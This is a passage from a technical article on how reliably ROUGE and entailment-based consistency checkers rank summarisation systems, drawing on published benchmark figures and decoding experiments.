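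However, this comparison rests on only 24 pairs, a fifth of the 120. ROUGE's tau of 0.08 corresponds to 13 agreements with the human ranking and 11 disagreements, and BERTScore's 0.42 to 17 and 7, so BERTScore's advantage is four pairs. If the 24 pairs were independent, 13 agreements would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The real uncertainty is larger because each system appears in several pairs. The intervals are wide even for whole datasets. By the older method, the 95% interval for ROUGE-2's tau on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, and using the full test set narrowed the SummEval intervals by only about half.

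Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures the best estimates the available data allow. The near-zero result on the second dataset makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance. Most of the paired systems were separate models from different research teams, so their summaries differed far more than those of a model and its compressed copy. Kocmi and colleagues found that translation metrics work better on related systems, and ROUGE may too, but neither SummEval nor REALSumm was designed to test this.

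### Why the human ranking is hard to settle

Tau can be low for close pairs because ROUGE misses a real difference in quality, as it does with LEAD-3 and Improve-abs. It can also be low because the systems are about equally good, in which case the human ranking is itself nearly random and no metric could match it reliably. When Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of 100 articles from the rated ones, two human rankings of the same systems had a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85. The rankings therefore disagreed on 8% to 10% of pairs, presumably mostly the closest ones.

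In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia defend metrics for close comparisons and also calculate how many human judgements such comparisons need. Even a perfect annotator, who gives every text exactly the score that people would give it on average, would have to rate many outputs, because their quality varies and a system's average depends on which ones are sampled. In machine translation, detecting a difference of 1 point on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 perfect judgements, or roughly twice as many from real crowd workers. The top five Chinese–English systems in a 2019 competition were less than 3 points apart.

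The same reasoning applies to summaries. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of s and two systems truly differ by d, a standard test needs about 26 × s² ÷ d² summaries from each system to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference. For a perfect expert on SummEval, Wei and Jia estimated s at 0.655 on the five-point scale, averaging over the four qualities. That gives:

| True difference in average rating | Summaries needed from each system |
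|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 280 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 |
| 0.05 | 4,500 |

SummEval has 100 summaries per system, enough to detect a difference of about a third of a point in average rating. Four of its strongest entries (BART, T5 and two versions of Pegasus) had average ratings between 4.50 and 4.57, so their order is largely due to chance. The one-third-point estimate treats the two systems' summaries as unrelated. Rating both systems on the same articles would reduce the number of summaries needed, but detecting a difference of 0.05 would probably still take a lot of them.

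Human judgements are noisy, but that does not make ROUGE the better judge. Wei and Jia separated the errors in a metric that more test documents would remove from those that would remain with any number of documents. On SummEval, a version of ROUGE that counts four-word sequences disagreed with the experts on about 30% of pairs of systems, and more documents would have removed almost none of that error. In translation, BERTScore was about as accurate as 600 human judgements per system, but for summaries no metric came close to the experts, no matter how few expert judgements Wei and Jia used.

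### What large gaps show

Deutsch and colleagues found that every metric they tested, including ROUGE, agreed almost perfectly with human judgments when the scores were far apart. The systems in REALSumm fell into low, middle and high groups about 5 ROUGE points apart, and ROUGE separated the groups well. That fits the TAC data, where gaps of more than 4 ROUGE-2 points always matched the human ranking.

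Progress over several years can add up to a gap of that size. In SummEval, Pointer Generator, a 2017 system, scored 39.2 on ROUGE-1, 3.55 on relevance and 3.29 on coherence, while one version of Pegasus, from 2019, scored 44.1, 4.27 and 4.09. Researchers who reported small ROUGE gains in between were probably often wrong that a particular system was better, but the field as a whole was improving. Deutsch and colleagues compare this to stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model through many small, noisy updates, some of which make it worse.

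This argument works for a field that keeps only apparent improvements over many years. It is much less help to someone who must choose between two versions of a model today. It also works poorly for compression, where the aim is to lose as little quality as possible, because a series of small ROUGE losses that a team accepts as noise may add up to a real drop in quality.

### How the choice of reference changes the ranking

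Most summarisation datasets have one reference per document, so the 79% of recent papers that use ROUGE generally depend on one writer's choice of words. *References Matter* tested how much that choice affects the ranking of systems. SummEval has eleven human-written references for each article, and Casola and colleagues added summaries from four large language models to those of the 16 original systems. They picked one reference per article at random, ranked all 20 systems, and repeated this 100 times. The average tau between two of these rankings was:

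| Metric | Average tau between rankings |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 |

With ROUGE-1, switching between two equally legitimate sets of references therefore reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs of systems. In some cases, the tau between two rankings was slightly negative.

BLEURT, the most stable metric, uses a language model that its developers trained to predict human ratings. Despite its stability, BLEURT typically agreed with human ratings of individual summaries less well than ROUGE did when there was only a single reference.

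The instability comes partly from using only 100 articles. If each article's reference is a random choice, lucky and unlucky matches tend to cancel out over a larger test set, but a consistent difference in style between two groups of writers would not. The size of the gaps matters too. On the SummEval articles, the four language models were within 1.6 ROUGE-1 points of each other, and their rankings had an average tau of about 0.6. On 489 articles from DUC 2004, they were spread over 10 points, and the average tau was 0.99. The paper attributes the second result to the very short summaries in that dataset, but the wide gaps and larger number of articles probably contributed.

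For individual documents, the choice of reference affected ROUGE scores more than the choice of system. When Casola and colleagues scored the human-written summaries in SummEval against each other, the highest and lowest scores for the same article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average. Scores across all the systems spanned less than 20 points, and scores across the language models spanned much less. The comparison is rough because the two ranges come from slightly different sets of references, but Casola and colleagues conclude that variation due to the reference often exceeds the variation among leading models.

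Using several references helps, especially if one averages a summary's scores across them. Averaging gave steadier rankings than Lin's method, which keeps only the best score. With more than three references per article, averaged ROUGE-L was more stable on SummEval than BERTScore, whereas ROUGE with Lin's method needed five to ten references to match BERTScore with one. For datasets with a single reference, the researchers recommend metrics based on trained models.

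They also checked whether automatic scores match human ratings of text written by large language models. Three graduate students rated one-sentence summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres, written by four models from 2024 and by people. For individual summaries, the correlation between the metrics and the ratings was weak or absent, and extra references didn't improve it. Four models were too few to calculate a meaningful system-level correlation. On average, GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE-1 score, 2 points above Claude 3.5 in second place, but the lowest ratings of the four for coherence and relevance. The students also chose its summary as the best one least often, though they gave it the highest rating for factual consistency.

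The students also tended to rate the models' summaries above the human ones. This undermines ROUGE's basic assumption that a summary is better the more closely it resembles the reference. The problem is worse for CNN/Daily Mail, where the SummEval experts gave the reference highlights 3.77 for relevance and 4.47 for consistency, while the version of Pegasus mentioned above got 4.27 and 4.85. Some highlights contained links or teasers for other articles, which the experts counted as unsupported content. A system that imitated such material more closely could gain half a point of ROUGE while producing worse summaries.

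## How entailment scores measure factual consistency

ROUGE rankings depend on the choice of reference, and some references contain claims that the source doesn't support. An entailment score avoids both problems by comparing each summary with its source.

An entailment model reads two texts, called the premise and the hypothesis, and outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, one for each possible relation between the texts (entailment, contradiction or neutral). Developers train the model on hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs, each labelled with one of these relations.

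An entailment check uses the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Published descriptions sometimes reverse this. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) write in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that a summary should ideally entail the document, but a later experiment in the same paper uses the probability that the document entails the summary.

### Scoring sentence by sentence

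Early researchers gave the model the whole document and the whole summary at once. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, cite an accuracy of 52% for this method, barely better than guessing. They attributed this to a mismatch in length, since the models were trained on pairs of single sentences but had to handle articles with dozens. In one of their examples, no sentence of the document supported the last of three summary sentences, yet the model gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the whole summary.

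Their method, SummaC, has four steps:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Give the entailment model every pair of a source sentence (the premise) and a summary sentence (the hypothesis), and record the probability of entailment.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability.
4. Average those highest values.

Suppose a source has three sentences: "Inspectors found cracks in the old bridge", "The council voted on Monday to close the bridge" and "The work will take six months". The model might give a two-sentence summary these probabilities:

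| Summary sentence | Cracks | Vote | Six months | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council will close the bridge." | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| "A lorry had damaged the bridge." | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The summary's score is (0.92 + 0.20)/2 = 0.56. (Laban and colleagues put the source sentences in rows and the summary sentences in columns, which doesn't affect the result.)

Taking the highest value makes sense because a summary sentence needs support from only one place in the source. A reader can also see from the low value in the second row which sentence to check. The score doesn't measure coverage, so deleting the lorry sentence would raise it to 0.92, even though the summary would no longer explain why the bridge is closing.

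This basic version is called SummaC-ZS, for "zero-shot", because it needs no training beyond that of the entailment model. Taking the maximum score makes it vulnerable to false matches. If each unrelated source sentence has a 1% chance of getting a high score by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, an article of 33 such sentences has a 28% chance (1 − 0.99³³) of producing at least one false match.

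*SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on telephone conversations. When the entailment model saw only the passage that annotators had selected for a statement, it correctly rejected 63.6% of the unsupported statements. When the program searched the whole conversation and kept the best match, the figure fell to 39.7%. The share of supported statements the model accepted rose slightly, from 88.4% to 92.2%.

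### Learning from the whole row

A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a calculation that uses all the values in a row. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 50 equal bins and counts how many source sentences fall into each. With five bins instead of 50, each 0.2 wide, the bridge example would give these counts:

| Summary sentence | Lowest bin | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest bin |
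|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council will close the bridge." | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "A lorry had damaged the bridge." | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small trained layer, with one weight per bin, turns each row of counts into a score. The summary's score is again the average over its sentences. The layer can therefore learn how much weight to give a single high value, but a low score is harder to trace to a particular source sentence.

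SummaC-Conv's training examples came from FactCC, an earlier consistency checker. FactCC's developers took sentences from news articles and altered them by rule. Paraphrases served as consistent examples, and changes such as negation produced inconsistent ones. The developers made a million examples this way and trained a model to classify a whole summary as consistent or inconsistent with a whole document. SummaC-Conv has so few weights to learn that 10,000 of those examples were enough.

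The choice of entailment model mattered as much as the splitting. Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of consistent summaries a checker accepts and the share of inconsistent ones it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. With an entailment model trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, SummaC-ZS scored 56.4% when comparing whole texts and 70.3% when comparing individual sentences. After further training on VitaminC, it scored 72.1% both ways.

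VitaminC pairs Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual correction with claims that one version supports and the other refutes. Both versions share a topic and most of their wording, so a model can't rely on these to tell which version supports the claim. Near-identical summaries pose a similar problem.

### Longer passages and harder examples

Checking a summary against one source sentence at a time fails when the evidence is spread over several. If a source reads "The old bridge closes in January. It will reopen in June", neither sentence alone entails the summary "The old bridge will reopen in June", because the first doesn't mention reopening and the second refers to the bridge only as "it".

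AlignScore, from 2023, splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and compares each summary sentence with every chunk. It then averages the highest score for each sentence, as SummaC-ZS does. It also uses a different model, which is small by current standards at 355 million weights but was trained on 4.7 million examples from many language tasks, including entailment and paraphrase detection. The model's output is a general measure of how well one text supports another.

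MiniCheck takes the opposite approach to training, with few examples that are hard by design. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes how GPT-4 wrote most of them. Starting from a claim, a program breaks it into separate facts, such as "the bridge will reopen in June". For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination:

- "The bridge closes at the start of January."
- "The closure will last five months."

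GPT-4 then writes a document containing both pieces of information, and another that leaves one out. The two documents are otherwise much alike, but only the first supports the claim. GPT-4 also checks that the fact has lost its support. A second procedure starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, the program deletes the passage's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts the remaining sentences still support.

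Training AlignScore's own model on the resulting 14,000 examples raised its average balanced accuracy on a large benchmark from 70.4% to 72.7%. The model stayed the same size, so size can't explain the improvement. The best version of MiniCheck, which has 770 million weights, scored 74.7% after training on those examples and 21,000 ordinary entailment pairs.

MiniCheck estimates the probability that the source supports each summary sentence, then labels the sentence supported or unsupported, normally with a cut-off of 0.5. The unsupported label covers both contradicted and neutral sentences, because both count as inconsistent with the source. Breaking sentences into separate facts before checking them made little difference to accuracy but required two to four times as much computation.

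### What happens to the false job figure

Suppose an article says that a company cut 300 jobs in March. ROUGE gives the same score to "the firm cut 300 jobs in March" and "the company cut 900 jobs in March". An entailment model should give the first sentence a high probability of being entailed by the article and the second a low one, because a report of 300 job cuts does not entail that there were 900.

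How far the summary's score falls depends on the other sentences. Say the summary has three sentences, the model gives 0.95 to every true one, and it gives 0.05 to the false one:

| Way of combining the sentences | With "firm" | With "900" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Lowest value | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

If such an error appeared in 5% of a compressed model's summaries, the system's mean score on a scale of 0 to 100 would fall by 1.5 points with averaging and by 4.5 points with the lowest value, while ROUGE-1 would fall by 0.09. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of consistency metrics, warns that averaging can hide a single wrong detail in an otherwise correct summary. It suggests taking the lowest value instead, although this rejects more summaries that are fine.

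The probabilities in this example are invented. Real models sometimes give a false sentence a high entailment probability, and only tests against human labels can show how often this happens.

### Entailment and ROUGE on the same summaries

Maynez and colleagues ran an early test on XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. For each of 500 articles, they collected the reference and summaries from four systems, 2,500 summaries in all. Three trained annotators marked any words in each summary that the article didn't support. More than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported material. The rate for the references was 76.9%, because BBC journalists had written them as introductions and often included facts that don't appear in the rest of the article.

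For the automatic score, Maynez and colleagues used a simple entailment model with the whole article as the premise. They measured how well the ranking of individual summaries by each metric matched the human labels, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match:

| Metric | Correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 |
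| ROUGE-L | 0.16 |

The entailment model's correlation was more than twice ROUGE's, even though the model was trained on single sentences and applied to whole articles. At 0.43, the correlation is still only moderate.

The paper also allows a comparison at the level of systems:

| System | ROUGE-1 | Entailed, according to the model | Faithful, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertS2S | 38.4 | 41.8% | 26.9% |
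| PtGen | 30.0 | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| TConvS2S | 30.9 | 29.6% | 21.5% |
| TranS2S | 32.3 | 34.6% | 20.7% |

The entailment model ordered five of the six possible pairs of systems as people did, for a tau of 0.67. ROUGE-1 ordered only three correctly, for a tau of 0. PtGen and TConvS2S were the only pair less than a point apart on ROUGE-1, and the entailment model ordered them as people did while ROUGE didn't. The entailment model misordered the pair that people rated closest. TConvS2S had four more faithful summaries than TranS2S out of 500, but the model scored TranS2S 5 percentage points higher. Four systems are far too few to support a firm conclusion, and these were separately built models rather than versions of one model.

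Maynez and colleagues then used entailment to choose among the four systems' summaries, picking the one with the highest probability of entailment for each article. People had labelled 31.5% of the chosen summaries faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system, a difference of about 23 articles out of 500. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so anyone judging by ROUGE would have rejected the change. After further training on the human labels, 31.7% of the entailment model's choices were faithful, and their ROUGE-1 score was 37.3.

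They also pointed out that a system could get a high entailment score by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails, and recommended using entailment together with a reference-based score.

### Larger benchmarks

Later tests pooled many sets of human labels. The SummaC benchmark combines six, all for news summaries, and has 5,212 test summaries. Laban and colleagues used balanced accuracy because the share of consistent summaries ranges from 7% in one set to 91% in another. A program that accepted every summary would be right 91% of the time on the latter set, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

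| Checker | Balanced accuracy on the SummaC benchmark |
|---|---|
| Entailment on whole texts (MNLI) | 61.3% |
| FactCC | 62.8% |
| QuestEval (compares answers to questions) | 69.4% |
| SummaC-ZS | 72.1% |
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4% |

Scores vary widely between the datasets behind these averages. SummaC-Conv scored 89.5% on one set of CNN/Daily Mail summaries but only 66.4% on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled, where SummaC-ZS scored 58.4%. General-purpose models have since outperformed both. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had the open model Qwen 3 label the same XSum summaries and measured 79.4%.

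*TRUE* covers more kinds of text. It has 11 datasets with about 105,000 examples, but only some 5,200 of these are summaries, and the rest come from dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrasing. Its measure is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen consistent text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing again gives 50, but this measure needs no cut-off between good and bad scores. All the metrics compared the text with its source. The averages leave out two datasets that overlap with SummaC's training data:

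| Metric | Average | SummEval | XSum (239 summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, 11 billion weights | 81.5 | 80.5 | 83.8 |
| SummaC-ZS | 81.4 | 81.7 | 78.1 |
| BERTScore | 71.4 | 77.2 | 49.5 |
| FactCC | 66.7 | 75.9 | 64.9 |
| Word overlap | 63.8 | 61.4 | 51.1 |

On the XSum summaries, word overlap with the source and BERTScore did no better than guessing. A version of the entailment model with under a tenth of the weights had a lower average, 76.8, so size helps. Combining the entailment model, SummaC-ZS and a question-answering metric raised the average to 86.0, so the three make partly different mistakes.

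Some of the metrics' apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. The researchers examined 80 examples that all three metrics had apparently got wrong, and in 35 of them the label was wrong. In a random sample of 100 examples, ten labels were wrong. With this many label errors, even an accurate checker can't score close to 100.

### The latest standings

The benchmark with the most current results is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced with ten datasets and about 13,000 test claims. A claim is usually a sentence, though in some datasets it is a whole summary. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* announced an extra dataset, RAGTruth, which mixes news summaries with other kinds of text. The test now has 29,320 claims, more than half of them from RAGTruth. Four of the original datasets, with about 2,600 claims in total, contain only summaries of news articles, interviews or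 meetings. The other six are mostly language models' answers to questions.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the standings on 15 November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson sell the top system, also called GauntletScore, which asks several commercial models about each part of a claim and combines their answers. It averaged 79.51% over the 11 datasets, compared with 79.45% for nimble-v4-max, the best entry on the public leaderboard. *HalluGuard* (2025) reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model.

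The added dataset is an easy one for recent checkers, so averages from before and after its addition aren't comparable. Recalculating the newer results on the original ten datasets gives a fairer picture:

| Checker | Results from | Ten datasets | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 2024 | 67.9% | 51.1% | 61.5% |
| AlignScore | 2024 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 71.4% |
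| MiniCheck | 2024 | 74.7% | 69.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3% | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 76.7% | 69.1% | 76.3% |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 78.4% | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

Overall accuracy has risen steadily, but not on CNN/Daily Mail summaries. MiniCheck's 2024 score there is higher than nimble-v4-max's, and GauntletScore is the only clear improvement. Hobbs and Hinson attribute its advantage largely to checking a summary one sentence at a time to isolate a single wrong detail, which is the idea behind SummaC. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries in that dataset, while one of the models it uses caught 21 on its own.

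SummaC-ZS and AlignScore look worse here than in earlier tests partly because LLM-AggreFact fixes the cut-off at the middle of each metric's scale, while the SummaC benchmark allowed a separate cut-off for each dataset. SummaC-Conv dropped more, to 62.1% overall, which is below the simpler SummaC-ZS that it had previously outperformed. The cut-off affects verdicts on individual summaries but not comparisons of two systems' average scores.

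Small gaps between checkers' scores, like those between summarisers' scores, are weak evidence that one is better than another. GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5% and contains the runner-up's score. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives another leading checker an interval of 77.6% to 79.6%. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, which include only 57 unsupported examples, GauntletScore's interval is wider, from 69.8% to 83.0%.

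### From single summaries to pairs of systems

All these benchmarks test whether a checker can pick out bad summaries from a varied collection. Ranking two versions of a system is a different task, but a little algebra connects them. Suppose a share c of a system's summaries is consistent, and a checker accepts a share T of the consistent ones and rejects a share R of the inconsistent ones. The share it accepts overall is

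cT + (1 − c)(1 − R)

If T and R are the same for both systems, the gap the checker measures is the true gap multiplied by T + R − 1. Balanced accuracy is (T + R)/2, so the multiplier equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. At 50% balanced accuracy, the multiplier is zero, so the checker measures no gap even if the systems differ.

The compressed model in the earlier example introduces an error into 5% of its summaries. With the accuracies measured on CNN/Daily Mail summaries, GauntletScore would show a gap of 5 × 0.53 = 2.6 points, and nimble-v4-max a gap of 5 × 0.35 = 1.8 points. Even a mediocre checker would therefore rank the two systems correctly, given enough documents.

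This argument is weakest in assuming that T and R are the same for both systems. Suppose nine in ten of each system's summaries are consistent, but the checker accepts 95% of one system's consistent summaries and only 93% of the other's, perhaps because the second paraphrases more. That difference alone creates a gap of 1.8 points, as large as the whole gap that nimble-v4-max would measure in the example, and more documents wouldn't remove it. Two versions of one model are less likely to differ in style than two unrelated systems, and summaries that are identical in both versions can't contribute to such a gap. But we can't determine from a benchmark score whether T and R are equal for a particular pair.

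The errors that separate two near-identical systems may not be as easy to catch as those in the benchmark. One dataset in *TRUE*, PAWS, gives some encouragement. It contains 8,000 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, many made by swapping two words or names, such as "producer" and "drummer". Word overlap scored 51.1 on these pairs, close to guessing, while the large entailment model scored 86.4 and SummaC-ZS 88.2. Entailment models can therefore detect small changes that reverse a meaning. However, these are isolated sentences with deliberate swaps, whereas a summary checker must first find the relevant passage in an article.

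On real summaries with similar wording, the metrics often disagree. Ye and colleagues generated pairs of similar summaries from the same model and compared SummaC-Conv with SBERTScore, which measures how close each summary sentence is in meaning to the nearest source sentence. The two metrics preferred different summaries in 27% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, whereas random choices would differ in about 50%. If one summary in such a pair was more consistent, one of the metrics must have picked the wrong one, but nobody had labelled the pairs by hand, so we can't tell which.

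Entailment metrics can also rank whole systems differently. Lin, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-Prompt-Refine*, scored six systems that write abstracts for biomedical papers. The new system came first on AlignScore and MiniCheck but fourth on SummaC. Two of the other systems were almost tied on AlignScore, at 66.7 and 66.8 out of 100, but 3 points apart on MiniCheck, so whether they look equal depends on which metric is used.

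## Experiments that change only the decoding method

When a team changes only the decoding method, any difference in the scores comes from how the model chooses words. Several such experiments report both ROUGE and a consistency score. Switching from greedy decoding to beam search, or adding a step that checks the summary against the source, usually changes ROUGE-L by less than two points and sometimes lowers it. Consistency scores often improve by 5 to 15 points with the same changes. Random sampling clearly worsens both scores.

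### How the methods choose words

Suppose a model is summarising an article about a bridge that will close for six months, and its summary so far is "The bridge will close for". For the next word, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "two", 0.4 to "six" and 0.1 to "several".

Greedy decoding would pick "two", and beam search would pick whichever word led to the more probable sentence. Three other methods work as follows:

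- Nucleus sampling picks at random, but only among the most probable words. With a threshold of 0.9, it would choose between "two" and "six".
- Reranking lets beam search or sampling produce several complete summaries, scores each one against the article and returns the best.
- Lookahead checks the article at every word. It completes the summary once with "two" and once with "six", scores both results for consistency, and adds each score, multiplied by a weight, to the word's log probability.

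Reranking and lookahead can both lead to "six", but only if the consistency score detects that "two" is wrong.

### Five methods on one model

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested all five methods on BART in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*. FactCC gives the percentage of summaries that a trained checker accepts as consistent. DAE checks the grammatical links between words, such as who did what, and gives the percentage of summaries with an unsupported link, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of 200 summaries per method in which a majority of three crowd workers found no factual error.

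On CNN/Daily Mail:

| Method | ROUGE-L | FactCC | DAE errors | No error, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 30.93 | 69.6 | 8.2 | 92.5% |
| Nucleus sampling | 27.64 | 54.1 | 21.6 | 81.5% |
| Beam search | 29.99 | 84.2 | 3.3 | 98.0% |
| Beam search + reranking | 30.08 | 90.3 | 1.9 | 98.5% |
| Beam search + lookahead | 28.66 | 86.1 | 1.7 | 98.5% |

On XSum:

| Method | ROUGE-L | FactCC | DAE errors | No error, according to people |
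|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 36.16 | 23.5 | 65.4 | 45.0% |
| Nucleus sampling | 31.15 | 21.0 | 76.2 | 32.0% |
| Beam search | 37.11 | 23.0 | 63.5 | 43.5% |
| Beam search + reranking | 36.42 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 49.5% |
| Beam search + lookahead | 35.27 | 23.4 | 50.0 | 56.5% |

Greedy decoding and beam search make the fairest comparison because neither uses a consistency score. On CNN/Daily Mail, greedy decoding scored 0.94 ROUGE-L points higher, almost twice the usual gap between leading systems. But people found errors in 15 of its 200 summaries and in only four from beam search, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Beam search also scored better on FactCC and DAE. On XSum, beam search scored 0.95 ROUGE-L points higher, but people found about as many errors in its summaries (113) as in those from greedy decoding (110).

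ROUGE can also barely change while consistency improves. When Wan and colleagues widened the beam of another model, Pegasus, from two partial summaries to ten, ROUGE-L on CNN/Daily Mail went from 30.67 to 30.66. FactCC rose from 57.8 to 65.3, and DAE errors fell from 11.4 to 8.2.

Adding reranking to beam search barely changed ROUGE-L on CNN/Daily Mail and lowered it by 0.7 points on XSum. Lookahead lowered it by 1.3 points on CNN/Daily Mail and 1.8 on XSum. Crowd workers still chose the lookahead summaries as the most informative of the five on both datasets, which suggests that the lower scores weren't caused by missing important content. The workers didn't agree closely with each other, so the size of that advantage is uncertain. Wan and colleagues suggest that lookahead lowers ROUGE partly because many XSum references contain unsupported claims, which a more faithful summary won't match.

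### Beam search and greedy decoding on other models

Ye and colleagues compared decoding methods on four models using AlignScore, which measures how well the source supports a summary. On XSum the scores were:

| Model | Beam search | Greedy | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 58.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 50.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 | 80.5 | 60.2 |

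The decoding method matters less for the two newer models. A likely reason is that they have had alignment tuning, which Yang and colleagues found concentrates probability on fewer words. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model has 3 billion weights and GPT-J has 6 billion.

Ye and colleagues published ROUGE-L only for beam search. However, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, reported both scores for beam search and greedy decoding on XSum and on Reddit posts:

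| Dataset | Model | AlignScore, greedy | AlignScore, beam | ROUGE-L, greedy | ROUGE-L, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | GPT-J | 83.5 | 89.2 | 26.01 | 26.74 |
| Reddit | Mistral 7B | 82.7 | 87.9 | 25.02 | 25.32 |
| Reddit | Llama 2 7B | 77.7 | 84.9 | 23.33 | 24.31 |
| XSum | GPT-J | 52.7 | 64.0 | 24.41 | 25.13 |
| XSum | Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 66.3 | 31.16 | 30.65 |
| XSum | Llama 2 7B | 57.6 | 65.8 | 27.76 | 30.36 |

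Beam search had a higher AlignScore than greedy decoding in all six comparisons, by 5 to 11 points. The ROUGE-L gap was under one point in five of the six, and for Mistral on XSum, greedy decoding had the higher ROUGE-L.

Choi and colleagues scored beam-search summaries against greedy ones and found an average ROUGE-1 of only 47, so the two methods' summaries are not nearly identical here. The methods' close ROUGE averages therefore come partly from different summaries that happen to match the references about equally well.

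AlignScore is itself an automatic measure, but Choi and colleagues checked it against a small set of human judgements. They took 100 pairs of Reddit summaries in which only one summary scored above 0.5 on AlignScore's scale of 0 to 1. Student volunteers picked the summary that better conveyed the post's most important points, and in 69 pairs they picked the one with the higher AlignScore. The summaries came from two differently trained models, so this doesn't directly test comparisons of decoding methods.

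### Grading with the score that chose the summary

Reranking will nearly always raise the score it uses, even if the summaries get no better. Suppose a program picks the highest-scoring of ten independent candidates whose scores follow a bell curve. On average, the winner's score is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the score's correlation with true consistency is r, true consistency rises by only r × 1.54 standard deviations, which is 0.31 when r = 0.2.

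Wan and colleagues' results for reranking with one score at a time show the effect. These are the figures for XSum:

| Score used to choose | FactCC | DAE errors | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (beam search's own choice) | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 |
| FactCC | 41.9 | 63.5 | 37.0 |
| DAE | 23.3 | 50.8 | 37.3 |
| QuestEval | 23.1 | 60.4 | 41.2 |

Choosing summaries by FactCC raised their FactCC score by 19 points but barely changed the other two scores. Someone who looked only at FactCC would conclude that the summaries had become far more accurate.

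The reranking in the main comparison used a weighted mix of FactCC, DAE, QuestEval and a version of BERTScore that compares the summary with the source, so none of those scores is independent evidence that it worked. The human ratings are independent but inconclusive. On XSum, the number of error-free summaries rose from 87 to 99 out of 200, which could easily be chance.

The evidence for lookahead is stronger. Lookahead was guided by BERTScore against the source, so FactCC and DAE are more independent here, although Wan and colleagues did use all their metrics to set its weight. DAE errors on XSum fell by 13 points, while FactCC scores hardly changed. Human annotators judged 113 summaries error-free, up from 87, a gain of 13 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 23. Choi and colleagues later scored lookahead summaries with AlignScore, which the method had not used. AlignScore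 rose from 61.9 to 67.8 while ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 34.3. Some of the gain may come from extra copying, but the human judgements and AlignScore both indicate that consistency improved while ROUGE-L fell.

On CNN/Daily Mail, reranking and lookahead have little room to improve on beam search, because people found errors in just four of the 200 beam-search summaries. They found errors in three summaries with reranking and three with lookahead.

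A recent study leaves the score used for reranking out of its evaluation. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, generated 16 candidates per article and chose among them with FENICE or FIZZ. Both metrics break a summary into separate facts and use an entailment model to check each one against the source. With Llama 3 on XSum, the results were:

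| Method | ROUGE-L | FENICE | FIZZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 13.19 | 88.0 | 22.1 |
| Chosen by FENICE | 13.19 | not used | 27.4 |
| Chosen by FIZZ | 13.19 | 90.4 | not used |

ROUGE-L is the same to two decimal places, but summaries selected using either consistency metric, FENICE or FIZZ, score higher on the other. The two metrics work in similar ways and probably share some mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

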